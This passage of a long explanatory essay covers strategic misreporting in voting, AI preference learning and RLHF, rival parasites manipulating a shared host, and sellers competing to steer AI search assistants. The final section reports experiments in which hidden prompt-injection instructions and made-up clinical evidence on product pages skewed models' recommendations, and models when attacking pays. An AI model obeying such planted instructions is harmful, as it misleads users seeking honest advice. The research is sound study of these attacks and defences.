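Suppose the rule breaks ties alphabetically. One misreport is then enough to elect a, so each of the five could leave it to somebody else, as in the volunteer's dilemma. But ranking b last is unsafe here, because too many misreports can elect c. If each of the five independently misreports with probability 0.5, c wins only 3% of the time, but at probability 0.9, c wins 59% of the time.

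The voter who ranks c first, a second and b third has a safe misreport, which is to put a first and c second. This raises a to 13 points, level with b, and a wins the tie. No other voter has the same preferences, so there is no danger of overshooting.

Slinko and White proved that under every rule the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers, there is some situation in which one voter can improve the result alone, by a misreport that remains safe if like-minded voters copy it. The danger of overshooting therefore cannot make such a rule strategyproof, though it may discourage some voters in particular elections.

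Voters can also undershoot. In one of Slinko and White's examples, 41 voters rank five candidates, and C wins if everyone is honest, but a group of voters prefers B. If eight or more of them cast a certain false vote, B wins. If only two to six do, E wins, whom they like less than C.

A safe misreport may still fail if too few voters make it. In the 2000 American presidential election, George W. Bush beat Al Gore in Florida by 537 votes, while 97,488 people there voted for Ralph Nader. Slinko and White point out that voters who preferred Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush could safely have voted for Gore.

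### Games among manipulating voters

Voters with different preferences may also misreport them at the same time. Elkind, Grandi and colleagues model this in *Games Gibbard–Satterthwaite Manipulators Play* as a game whose players are the voters who could each gain by misreporting if no one else did.

*Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules* (Grandi, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four voters, each of whom votes for one candidate. Their favourites are a, b, w and d, and the rule breaks ties in favour of w. The first two voters like w least, and each ranks the other's favourite second.

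| | Voter 2 votes for b (honest) | Voter 2 votes for a |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 votes for a (honest) | w wins | a wins |
| Voter 1 votes for b | b wins | w wins |

Each of them would rather give way than let w win, but would prefer that the other give way. If both do, their changes cancel out. The voter whose favourite is d can also stop them by voting for w, that voter's second choice, because a second vote for w makes w win whatever the first two do.

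Slinko and White's test assumes that voters with other preferences are honest, so a misreport that is safe by this test can be a mistake in these wider games. Suppose all five voters in the top row of the eleven-voter election rank b last. If the voter who likes c best is honest, c wins. If this voter makes the safe misreport, a beats c by 13 points to 12.

Elkind and colleagues sort the games between two such voters, each with one possible misreport, into six types. All six can occur under the Borda count, but only four can when each voter names a single candidate. When voters name one candidate, the game always has an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, however many manipulators there are. When each voter approves four candidates, there may be no such equilibrium. Under that rule, it is also computationally hard to check whether a misreport is at least as good as honesty whatever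 the other manipulators do. Elkind and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may protect elections.

The protection may be weak in practice, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most cases. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to misreport under eight voting methods, with limited information about the other votes. The networks found the Borda count comparatively easy to manipulate, and instant runoff, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, comparatively hard.

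### Several people teaching one AI

An AI that learns from several people has to combine their preferences, so the people may also have reason to misreport them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to one AI and several people. The AI tries to maximise their total payoff, but each person cares only about their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a cooking robot that makes one dish for both of them. The numbers come from an example by Fickinger and colleagues:

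| | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Ana and Ben are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both are honest, the robot makes pasta and each gets 0.4. If Ana instead claims to value curry at 1 and everything else at 0, the robot makes curry, so she gets 0.6 and Ben gets nothing. If Ben also exaggerates, in favor of soup, the two dishes tie and each person expects 0.3 from a coin toss.

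Unlike a voting rule, the robot has a utility, which is the true total. Ana's lie lowers that utility from 0.8 to 0.6, so she has manipulated the robot in both Ward's sense and the voting theorists' sense.

Using chance does not solve the problem. Gibbard proved in 1978 that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over simple rules, in each of which either one person chooses from a fixed set of options or only two results are possible. Fickinger and colleagues apply this to AIs that learn by watching people. They also show that, for one common learning method, a computer can quickly work out the best false demonstration. The method matches the average of what people do, so the calculation is like that of the office worker, who multiplies the temperature she wants by five and subtracts what the others ask for.

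Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Let *β* be how much people care about the direct results of their own demonstration, compared with what the AI does later. Suppose all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. In the simplest case, where everyone demonstrates one action, a person who gives a false demonstration loses at least *β* and gains at most *M*. So if *β* is greater than *M*, nobody has a reason to lie. A smaller *β* can still help. In a vote with three voters and three alternatives, a voter could gain by misreporting for a third of the possible preferences when *β* was 0, but for only a ninth when *β* was 1.

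Fickinger and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter took less than 24 hours to teach it to make racist comments. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where users would have faced consequences for such comments.

The remedy works less well when people do little of the work themselves, which is when an AI is most useful. In the earlier example with paperclips and staples, the person made two items and the robot made 90, so she would have lost little by giving a false demonstration. Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little. Ana would cook curry and Ben would cook soup, and the robot would never learn that both like pasta. Fickinger and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI reward people only for actions they have not chosen before, so that it also learns their second and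 third choices.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar penalty for lying. Suppose a city pays commuters to take the train, and pays more to those who seem attached to their cars. If the city asks commuters what they prefer, everyone will claim to love driving. If it learns from their behaviour, someone who prefers the train has to drive often to look like a car lover, and gets no payment on those days. Araldo and colleagues proved a limit on what such a person can gain. The limit is lower when the types of commuter are harder to tell apart, so a city that classifies commuters less accurately may be harder to cheat.

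### Lying to your own agent

People can also gain by misreporting their goals to a program that works only for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each describe their goals to a learning agent. The agents then play a repeated game, and each learns to play well according to the goals it was given.

In one example, two firms sell the same product, and their agents decide how much to make. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 0.5. The table shows where the agents' play settles, with profits based on the true cost.

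| What the firms tell their agents | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the true cost, 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Only firm 1 lies, giving 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both lie, giving 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Firm 1's agent thinks production is cheap, so it makes too much. This would hurt firm 1 if nothing else changed, but firm 2's agent responds to the lower price by making less. Firm 1 lies to its own agent to influence firm 2's. Firm 2 is worse off, so firm 1 also has a manipulation incentive in Ward's sense.

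If both firms lie, each earns less than if both had been honest, though their customers benefit from the lower price. Kolumbus and Nisan found that in another game, both users end up better off than if both had told the truth. They also found that in a class of games similar to matching pennies, each user can gain by lying alone, but when both lie as well as they can, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

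A second-price auction is designed to encourage honest bidding. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people bidding for themselves have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan show that people can have a reason to misstate this value to learning agents that bid for them repeatedly.

### Misreporting in human-feedback training

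Developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when these people differ in ways the training data does not record, this training in effect uses the Borda count. The eleven voters could therefore be annotators, and a, b and c three possible answers. If every annotator compares every pair, an answer's points are the number of comparisons it wins. The five who like a best can help it by marking c as better than b, but if all five do so, the model learns to prefer c.

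In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that two existing methods for learning from diverse annotators are not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single strategic annotator can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Their proof uses an annotator who disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

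They also used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method (one where no annotator gains by lying) can do *k* times worse than the best possible model. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that annotator and 0 to the others, and one further answer is worth 0.99 to all of them. A method that always follows one annotator, or picks one at random to follow, gives an average of 0.1, while the further answer would give 0.99.

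Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method works like the second thermostat. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the middle value for each feature of the answers. Annotators can still gain a little by lying, but they gain less as they judge more examples. The model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and judgements grow. These results require the model to be able to adjust each feature independently of the others, which may not be possible with real answers. For example, a longer answer is often more detailed.

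Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid the theorem in another way. They treat the model's work as a series of choices and show that a separate vote on each choice is strategyproof. This works because each choice has only two options, and because they assume that people's utilities from the separate choices add up. The votes count only which option people prefer, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. But two people who slightly prefer an option can still outvote a third who would suffer badly from it.

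*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another way to encourage honesty, which is to pay people so that truthful feedback is in their interest, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) instead assume that an attacker has changed some share of the data, and they limit the damage. Their approach does not depend on why people lie, but it gives annotators no reason to be honest.

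These theorems show what annotators could gain by lying, not how often they do it.

### Misreporting that doesn't lower the total

In *The Complexity of Manipulation of k-Coalitional Games on Graphs*, Barr, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) study an organiser who asks people to name their friends and then divides them into groups. Each person's utility is the number of their friends in their own group. They call it socially-aware manipulation when someone misreports their friends to gain utility without lowering total welfare.

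Suppose a teacher wants to divide five students into two groups so that everyone has at least one friend in their group. Omar and Pia name only each other as friends, and so do Ravi and Sam. Nina names Omar, Pia and Ravi. The teacher could put her with Omar and Pia, where she has two friends, or with Ravi and Sam, where she has one. If Nina hides her friendship with Ravi, the teacher has to put her with Omar and Pia. The other four have one friend each either way, so Nina may gain without making anyone worse off.

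A voting theorist would say that Nina has manipulated the teacher, but under Ward's definition she has not. If the teacher cares about the total number of friendships within groups, Nina has even cooperated with her, because the total is 6 instead of the 5 it might have been.

A misreport can also harm someone without changing the total. Suppose there are only four students, and the teacher wants as many friendships within groups as possible. Nina names Omar, Omar and Pia name each other, and Ravi names Nina. The teacher could put Nina with Omar and Pia and let Ravi work alone, or pair Nina with Ravi and Omar with Pia. Each division keeps three friendships. If Nina also falsely names Pia as a friend, the first division seems better. Nina gains a friend in her group and Ravi loses his only one. This is still socially-aware manipulation, but it is not a defection by Turner's definition with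 equal weights. By Ward's definition, Nina has manipulated neither the teacher, whose total is the same, nor Ravi, whose answers she did not influence.

In simulations based on a real social network, Barr and colleagues found that people could often misreport in this way. When the organiser maximises the total number of friendships, a computer can find the best such misreport efficiently. Finding it is computationally hard when the organiser only requires that everyone have a friend, or tries to help whoever has the fewest.

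## What do parasites that share a host show about rival manipulators?

Some parasites change the behaviour of the animal they live in, which biologists call host manipulation. A host often carries several parasites, and these may benefit from the same change or from opposite ones. Biologists therefore study host manipulation as a game in which the host is a shared target.

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* lives first in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, then in a stickleback, a small fish, and finally in a bird. To move on, it needs a fish to eat the copepod and later a bird to eat the fish. A young tapeworm dies if a fish eats the copepod too early. While the tapeworm is young, the copepod moves less, so fish are less likely to eat it. After about eleven days the tapeworm becomes infective, meaning it can survive in the fish, and the copepod becomes more active again. Two tapeworms in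 the same copepod therefore benefit from the same behaviour if they are the same age, but from opposite behaviour if one is infective and the other is still young.

### Reproductive success in place of utility

In these games, a parasite's payoff is its reproductive success, and an inherited trait takes the place of a policy. Biologists look for an unbeatable strategy, a trait that no rare mutant can improve on once the whole population has it. This is close to a Nash equilibrium, but natural selection produces it without any parasite working out a best response.

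Biologists differ on whether manipulation must harm the host. *Cooperation and conflict in host manipulation* (Cézilly, Perrot-Minnot and Rigaud, 2014) describes manipulation as raising the parasite's reproductive success at the host's expense, which is close to Ward's definition. *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* (Hafer, 2016) requires only that the parasite gains, and includes changes that keep the host alive. A young tapeworm that makes its copepod host keep still may protect the copepod from fish for a few days, so whether the copepod loses depends partly on when we measure.

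The comparison with people or computer programs is weak in several ways. A tapeworm does not choose or expect anything, so threats, promises and trust have no direct counterpart. Selection fits parasites to the conditions their ancestors usually met, so they may respond badly to a rare rival. Parasites in the same host may also be relatives, and a trait that makes a parasite sacrifice itself can spread if the relatives it helps carry the same trait. This is how altruism, in the biologists' fourfold classification, can evolve.

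### Brown's model of shared manipulation

Brown (1999), in *Cooperation and conflict in host-manipulating parasites*, modelled manipulation as something that parasites in the same host produce together. Each parasite uses its own resources to manipulate the host, but if the next host becomes more likely to eat the current one, all the parasites benefit equally, including any that made no effort.

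Vickery and Poulin (2009), in *The evolution of host manipulation by parasites*, built on this model, and their simplest equation is easy to work with. Suppose *N* parasites share a host, and each gives up a share *x* of its future offspring to manipulate it. The chance of reaching the next host is *p* without manipulation, and each unit of effort adds *b*. If the average effort is *x̄*, a parasite's reproductive success is

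*W* = (1 − *x*)(*p* + *bNx̄*).

Let *r* be the average relatedness between the parasites, which is 0 for strangers, 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for clones. When a mutation raises one parasite's effort by a unit, relatives with the same mutation also work harder, so the total rises by *R* = 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*. At the unbeatable effort, the offspring lost by working slightly harder equal the offspring gained:

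*p* + *bNx* = (1 − *x*)*bR*, so *x* = (*R* − *p*/*b*)/(*R* + *N*).

If the parasites can't reach the next host without manipulation, *p* is 0. Each stranger then makes an effort of 1/(*N* + 1), and each clone makes an effort of 1/2:

| Parasites in the host | Effort of each stranger | Strangers' total effort | Effort of each clone | Clones' total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
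| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

Unrelated parasites each put less effort into manipulating their host as the group grows, but their total effort still rises. Brown likewise found that low relatedness reduces manipulation without eliminating it. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, adding members makes it more likely that nobody acts.

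The strangers have a collective-action problem. If *b* is 0.1, each of ten strangers has an expected reproductive success of 0.083, as a share of what it could have with no effort and certain transmission. If all ten worked as hard as clones, each would get 0.25. But one that stopped working while the others continued would get 0.45, so selection favours doing less.

When parasites can also reach the next host without manipulation, manipulation may evolve only in groups above a certain size. The formula gives a positive effort only if *R* is greater than *p*/*b*. If *p* is twice *b*, unrelated parasites never manipulate the host, because their *R* is 1 in a group of any size. Full siblings manipulate it only in groups of more than three.

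Vickery and Poulin added competition for the host's resources. In their main model, each parasite loses a further share *N*/*K* of its offspring, where *K* measures how many parasites the host can support. If *K* is 10 and *p* is 0, the total effort of strangers is 0.45 for one parasite, 0.53 for two, 0.42 for five and 0.09 for nine. Crowding can therefore reduce manipulation, though the host still has to feed more parasites. This result depends on how the model represents competition. If competition removes a fixed proportion of the offspring a parasite would otherwise have had, it does not change the unbeatable effort.

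These equations assume that parasites share the work equally, but in the lancet flukes that infect ants, one parasite seems to do all of it. It attaches to the ant's brain and makes the ant cling to the tip of a blade of grass, where a sheep may eat it. That fluke dies, while the others in the ant's body infect the sheep. The flukes in one ant are probably clones, which would explain how this sacrifice could evolve, but Vickery and Poulin note that genetic data had yet to confirm that they are clones.

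### Two tapeworms with the same aim

In *When parasites disagree*, Hafer and Milinski (2015) tested what happens when tapeworms share a copepod. They bred the copepods in a laboratory, so none had encountered a parasite before. They exposed some to one or two tapeworms on day 0, some to one or two on day 7, and some to one on each of those days. They kept the rest uninfected. Tapeworms in the same copepod always came from different families.

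A machine dropped each plate of copepods by 3 millimetres to imitate a failed attack by a fish. Hafer and Milinski filmed the copepods every other day from day 9. They divided one minute into two-second intervals and counted how many of those intervals each copepod moved in. The person counting did not know which copepods were infected. The two experiments began with 1,992 copepods, but many did not become infected with every parasite they were exposed to, and the analysis covered 147 in the first experiment and 111 in the second.

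Young tapeworms clearly reduced activity, but two had no more effect than one. Once the tapeworms were infective, copepods with two were more active than copepods with one. This difference was statistically significant on day 15 for tapeworms from day 0 (*p* = 0.049) and on day 19 for those from day 7 (*p* = 0.026). Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the second tapeworm had no effect.

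We think this is only modest evidence of cooperation. Both p-values are fairly close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, Hafer and Milinski tested many days separately, and only 11 copepods had two tapeworms from day 0. The results also don't show whether the tapeworms adjusted to each other. In the model above, total effort rises with a second parasite, but it would also rise if each tapeworm did what it would have done alone.

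### Tapeworms with opposite aims

The results were clearer when an infective tapeworm shared a copepod with a young one. The activity of copepods with both never differed significantly from that of copepods with only the infective tapeworm, and from day 13 to day 17 they were significantly more active than copepods with only the young one. If each tapeworm had kept its usual effect, activity should have been somewhere in between.

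Older tapeworms are bigger, so Hafer and Milinski ran a second experiment in which one infective tapeworm shared a host with two young ones of about the same combined volume. The two young ones still had no detectable effect. Hafer and Milinski call the infective tapeworm's suppression of its rivals' manipulation sabotage.

In these experiments, a copepod with one infective tapeworm moved about as much as an uninfected one, so the older tapeworm's sabotage mainly removed the younger one's effect rather than making the copepod unusually active. The copepod's behaviour returned to normal, but the copepod lost whatever protection from fish it had gained by keeping still.

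### Rivals from different species

In a second study, *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* (2016), Hafer and Milinski added a roundworm, *Camallanus lacustris*, which also moves from copepods to fish and makes copepods less active while it is young. The two experiments covered 240 and 150 copepods, with 30 or 40 in each group. Hafer and Milinski measured activity as before and also timed how long each copepod took to start moving again after the drop.

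The table combines both studies:

| Infective parasite | Young parasite | Behaviour of copepods with both |
|---|---|---|
| Tapeworm | Tapeworm | As with the infective tapeworm alone |
| Roundworm | Roundworm | As with the infective roundworm alone |
| Roundworm | Tapeworm | As with the infective roundworm alone |
| Tapeworm | Roundworm | In between |

In the last pairing, copepods with both parasites were less active than those with only the infective tapeworm. They were more active than those with only the young roundworm just after the drop, but not after they had had time to recover. Young roundworms also reduce activity more than young tapeworms do, so the stronger manipulator may be harder to suppress.

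These results are surprising if we look only at what each parasite can lose. A young parasite dies if a fish eats the copepod too early, while an infective one that fails to attract a fish may only have to wait. Cézilly and colleagues therefore reported a prediction that the young parasite should win. Similarly, in the earlier contests between builders or lobbyists, the rival that values the prize more has a reason to try harder.

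Hafer and Milinski suggest that the infective parasite wins by using a mechanism it already needs to stop its own earlier effect on the copepod, so that it can become infective at the right time. That mechanism may also stop the same effect in a rival, even one from another species, if both use similar means. Suppression would then be a side effect, and the two parasites would not need to have met often enough to evolve a response to each other. Nobody has identified the mechanism, so this remains a hypothesis.

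How often rivals meet could still matter for other parasites. Cézilly and colleagues imagine parasite A in 5% of hosts and parasite B in 20%. If infections are independent, only 1% of hosts carry both, but an A parasite has a 20% chance of sharing its host with B, while a B parasite has a 5% chance of sharing with A. Selection to overpower the rival is therefore stronger on A, the rarer parasite.

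### How common are cooperation and sabotage?

Hafer lists 14 cases in which researchers looked for a conflict between parasites over a host's behaviour. We can sort the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| One parasite's effect mostly or completely prevailed | 6 |
| Both parasites affected the host's behaviour | 3 |
| Hosts with one parasite did not clearly differ from hosts with the other, so there was no clear conflict | 4 |
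| A pattern in wild hosts that experiments could not reproduce | 1 |

Researchers chose pairs of parasites that they expected to conflict, so these numbers do not show how common each outcome is in nature. Of the nine cases in the first two rows, four come from Hafer and Milinski's work on a single species of copepod. The other five come from studies of wild-caught hosts, which may have carried other parasites.

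Wild shrimp-like crustaceans with more of a certain roundworm were less affected by a fluke that makes them easier for birds to catch, but experiments did not show that the roundworm was blocking the fluke. Removing the roundworms did not restore the fluke's effect, and adding them to manipulated animals did not stop it.

In another of Hafer's cases, one parasite seems to protect the host from another. A microscopic parasite that passes from mothers to their young needs its crustacean host to survive and breed. A worm in the same host needs a bird to eat the host, and makes it swim nearer the surface. Wild crustaceans with both parasites swam at about the same depth as those with only the microscopic one. The microscopic parasite also manipulates the host, though, by turning males into females. Hafer adds that suppressing a rival might damage a host physically even when it restores normal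 behaviour.

Evidence of cooperation is also limited. Cézilly and colleagues describe an experiment in which two worms of one species changed a crustacean's reaction to light more than one worm did, but further worms added nothing. A study of naturally infected crustaceans of the same species had found that the number of worms made no difference. There are little more than hints of cooperation between worm species, such as lower levels of a brain chemical in crabs that carried more worms of two kinds. Cézilly and colleagues call the evidence on interactions between such parasites in invertebrates "surprisingly thin".

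The evidence that manipulation benefits a single parasite is also open to question, because a parasite can change its host's behaviour and reach its next host more often without the change in behaviour being the cause. In one well-known case, infected crustaceans have a visible orange parasite inside them, are less afraid of light, and are more likely to be eaten by fish. Later experiments found that neither the colour nor the reaction to light was the reason they were eaten more often.

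### Which predictions have biologists tested?

The prediction that each parasite does less in a larger group is hard to test because researchers observe the host's behaviour, not each parasite's effort. Hafer wrote in 2016 that nobody had directly measured how much energy it takes to manipulate a host or to suppress manipulation. The copepod experiments do not test the prediction about relatedness because they did not compare related parasites with unrelated ones.

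In *Genetics, intensity-dependence, and host manipulation in the trematode Curtuteria australis*, Leung, Keeney and Poulin (2010) tested for free-riding in a fluke that lives in the foot of a New Zealand cockle. When enough flukes settle in the tip of the foot, the cockle can no longer bury itself, and birds are about seven times as likely to eat it. A bird that eats the cockle takes in all its flukes. But fish bite off the tips of exposed feet, which kills the flukes there, while flukes at the base of the foot are safe. At one site, this killed more than 17% of all the flukes.

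A fluke at the base is therefore a free-rider. Leung and colleagues expected newcomers to settle at the base more often when many flukes were already in the tip. They exposed each of 53 cockles to 60 dyed larvae and later found 702 of the larvae in the cockles' feet. On average, 56% of the newcomers had settled in the tip and 23% at the base, with the rest in between. Instead of falling, the share of newcomers in the tip rose with the number of flukes already there (*p* = 0.027), though that number explained only about 16% of the variation between cockles.

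Leung and colleagues suggest that joining other flukes at the tip becomes more worthwhile as the group approaches the number it needs. This resembles a stag hunt with many players. Kinship probably does not explain the joining, because flukes in the same wild cockle are mostly unrelated. Earlier flukes might have damaged the skin and made the tip easier to enter, but flukes at the base did not attract newcomers in the same way.

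The experiment does not rule out free-riding in more crowded cockles. In cockles of this size, it takes about 100 to 150 flukes in the tip to prevent burrowing, and no cockle had more than 90 there at the start. Free-riding should be most common once there are enough flukes in the tip to prevent burrowing, because another fluke there takes on risk but adds little benefit.

Free-riding between species has even less support. Biologists have proposed that some parasites unable to manipulate a host seek out hosts that another species has already manipulated. Cézilly and colleagues describe two proposed examples. In the first, researchers disagree about whether the larvae swim where they would meet manipulated hosts. In the second, researchers kept some cockles above the sand and others below it, and the supposed free-riders infected both equally readily.

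## What happens when sellers compete to steer one AI system?

Researchers who study AI search can write the competing sellers' pages themselves and count how often the AI picks each product. This makes each seller's influence easier to measure than each parasite's effect on a shared host, which biologists can seldom determine.

When someone asks an AI assistant which camera to buy, the assistant may search the web and give text from several sellers' pages to a language model, which then recommends one or more products. The model processes all the pages together, so text on one page can change how it treats the others. Each seller can therefore gain by writing for the model as well as for customers.

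Marketers call this generative engine optimization. Some of it is harmless, such as listing a product's features more clearly. But some sellers invent evidence for their products, or hide instructions to the model where customers won't see them, a trick security researchers call prompt injection. The potential gains are growing. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* cites an estimate that chatbots were sending people to websites more than 230 million times a month by September 2025, three times as often as a year earlier.

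### The first demonstration

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) reported the first experiments with competing sellers in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They created 50 web pages for invented products and news stories, then asked two AI search products of the time, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to look through these pages and make recommendations.

In one test, Bing compared two similar invented cameras. After the researchers hid an instruction on one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Without the instruction, it had always recommended both, so the attack worked by making Bing recommend the rival less often. In another test, invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. The attack raised Bing's recommendation rate for the invented cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above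 the 57.9% for the real ones.

Nestaas and colleagues then had four listings compete and varied how many of them carried an attack. A seller that wasn't attacking did better by starting to, no matter how many others already were. But when all four attacked, every product was recommended less often than when none did. Nestaas and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

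If a seller's payoff is how often the model recommends its product, the four-listing results meet both conditions of a prisoner's dilemma: a seller always does better by attacking, but all the sellers would prefer that nobody attacked. If the payoff is sales, the results may not meet the second condition.

Suppose customers choose at random among the cameras an assistant recommends. If it always recommends two cameras from competing sellers, each seller gets half the sales. If one seller's attack cuts the other camera's recommendation rate to 40%, the attacker gets 80% of the sales. If both sellers attack and the assistant recommends just one of the cameras at random, each camera's recommendation rate falls from 100% to 50%, but each seller gets half the sales, as before the attacks.

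All the sellers can lose only if their combined gains shrink. This could happen if the model stops giving recommendations, as Claude 3 Opus often did when its input contained several attacks at once. But in tests with Perplexity, when a model recommended only one book, that book almost always carried an attack. A seller who profits only from being the sole recommendation therefore gets almost nothing when no one attacks, so it may have little to lose if everyone does.

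A newer experiment gives exact figures for each number of attackers. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products. One was from a real brand and nine were from invented brands, and all ten had the same price, rating and ingredients. Some of the invented brands added made-up clinical evidence to their descriptions. The table shows how often the models recommended each kind of brand:

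| Invented brands that added evidence | Real brand | Each invented brand with evidence | Each invented brand without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | – |

The models seem to choose the familiar name when the brands are otherwise tied. Evidence from only one brand breaks the tie, but when all nine add the same kind of evidence, they are tied again and the models go back to the familiar name.

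We don't think Chu and Hou's figures show a prisoner's dilemma, although they also call it that. The first condition holds, because an invented brand without evidence never got a recommendation. But the second fails, because the nine brands together get 6.2% of the recommendations if they all add evidence and nothing if none of them does.

The label still doesn't fit when the cost of the evidence is counted. If adding evidence costs each brand less than 0.7% of the market, all nine are better off than if none had added any, and if it costs more, the ninth brand has no reason to add it. The real brand loses, as does whichever invented brand started first, whose share falls from 80.2% to 0.7% as the others copy it.

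Other work raises the same question about what counts as a loss. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) tested ways of rewriting pages to raise their visibility in AI answers. When 80% of competitors had also rewritten their pages, the simpler methods left a page less visible than if nobody had rewritten anything. But if visibility is a share of one answer, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out, rewriting mostly moves it from one seller to another. The survey also cautions that the experiments by Nestaas and colleagues do not show where competition on the real web would settle.

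### Hu's repeated game

Sellers compete for months or years, so one that attacks today may face retaliation tomorrow. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma that two sellers play again and again. In each round, they compete for a market worth 1. The model has four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds.
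- *c* is the cost of an attack.
- *β* is what the market is worth if both attacks succeed. It is less than 1 because the answers get worse and users lose trust.
- *δ* is how much a seller values a profit of 1 in the next round, compared with a profit of 1 now.

If both sellers hold back, each gets *R* = 1/2. If only one attacks, it takes the whole market when it succeeds and half when it fails, so it expects *T* = (1 + *p*)/2 − *c*. The other expects *S* = (1 − *p*)/2. If both attack, each expects half of a market that shrinks with probability *p*², minus the cost of attacking:

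*Q* = 1/2 − (1 − *β*)*p*²/2 − *c*.

Suppose each seller holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later round. A seller that always holds back gets *R* in each round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. One that attacks first gets *T* once and *Q* from then on. Holding back is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δQ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

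*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *Q*) = (*p* − 2*c*)/(*p* + (1 − *β*)*p*²).

Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time, an attack costs 0.02 of a month's profit from the relevant searches ($20 if that profit is $1,000), and the market halves if both sellers succeed. Then *T* is 0.88, *R* is 0.50, *Q* is 0.32 and *S* is 0.10. An attacker gains 0.38 in the first month and loses 0.18 in every month after that. The threshold is 0.38/0.56, or about 0.68, so sellers who value next month's profit at 70% of this month's will hold back.

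### Why can a partial defence make things worse?

Now suppose the search company improves its defences, so that attacks succeed only 40% of the time:

| Success rate | Gain in the first month | Loss in each later month | Threshold for *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Sellers with a *δ* of 0.7 held back before the defence halved the success rate of attacks. They now attack, and at least one attack succeeds in 64% of months. Retaliation deters them less because the defence roughly halves the gain from attacking first but cuts the later loss to a third of its former size. That loss comes mainly from months when both attacks succeed, which are now a quarter as common.

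At a success rate of 10%, the cost of attacking cancels 40% of what an attacker would otherwise gain in the first month, and the same sellers again refrain from attacking. If attacks cost nothing, the threshold is 1/(1 + (1 − *β*)*p*), which rises as *p* falls, so any defence that reduces the success rate without stopping attacks completely makes restraint harder to sustain. Hu therefore recommends raising the cost of attacks as well. In the example, if the defence that halves the success rate also triples the cost to 0.06, the threshold falls to 0.58.

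Hu also describes a "futile defense region", where limiting the success rate changes nothing. When *δ* is 0.7, the most profitable success rate in the example is about 43%, so a limit of 60% would not affect a seller who could choose any lower rate. This assumes that both sellers always attack with the same strength. If each chose its own strength, and stronger attacks cost no more, both would use the strongest attack available. Any limit below that attack's success rate would then change their payoffs, though it could still backfire.

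The result also depends on how sellers retaliate. If they punish each attack once, as in tit-for-tat, the threshold is 1 − 2*c*/*p*. A lower success rate then always makes restraint easier, but the threshold is much higher, at 0.95 when attacks succeed 80% of the time and 0.90 when they succeed 40%.

### Many sellers and unequal sellers

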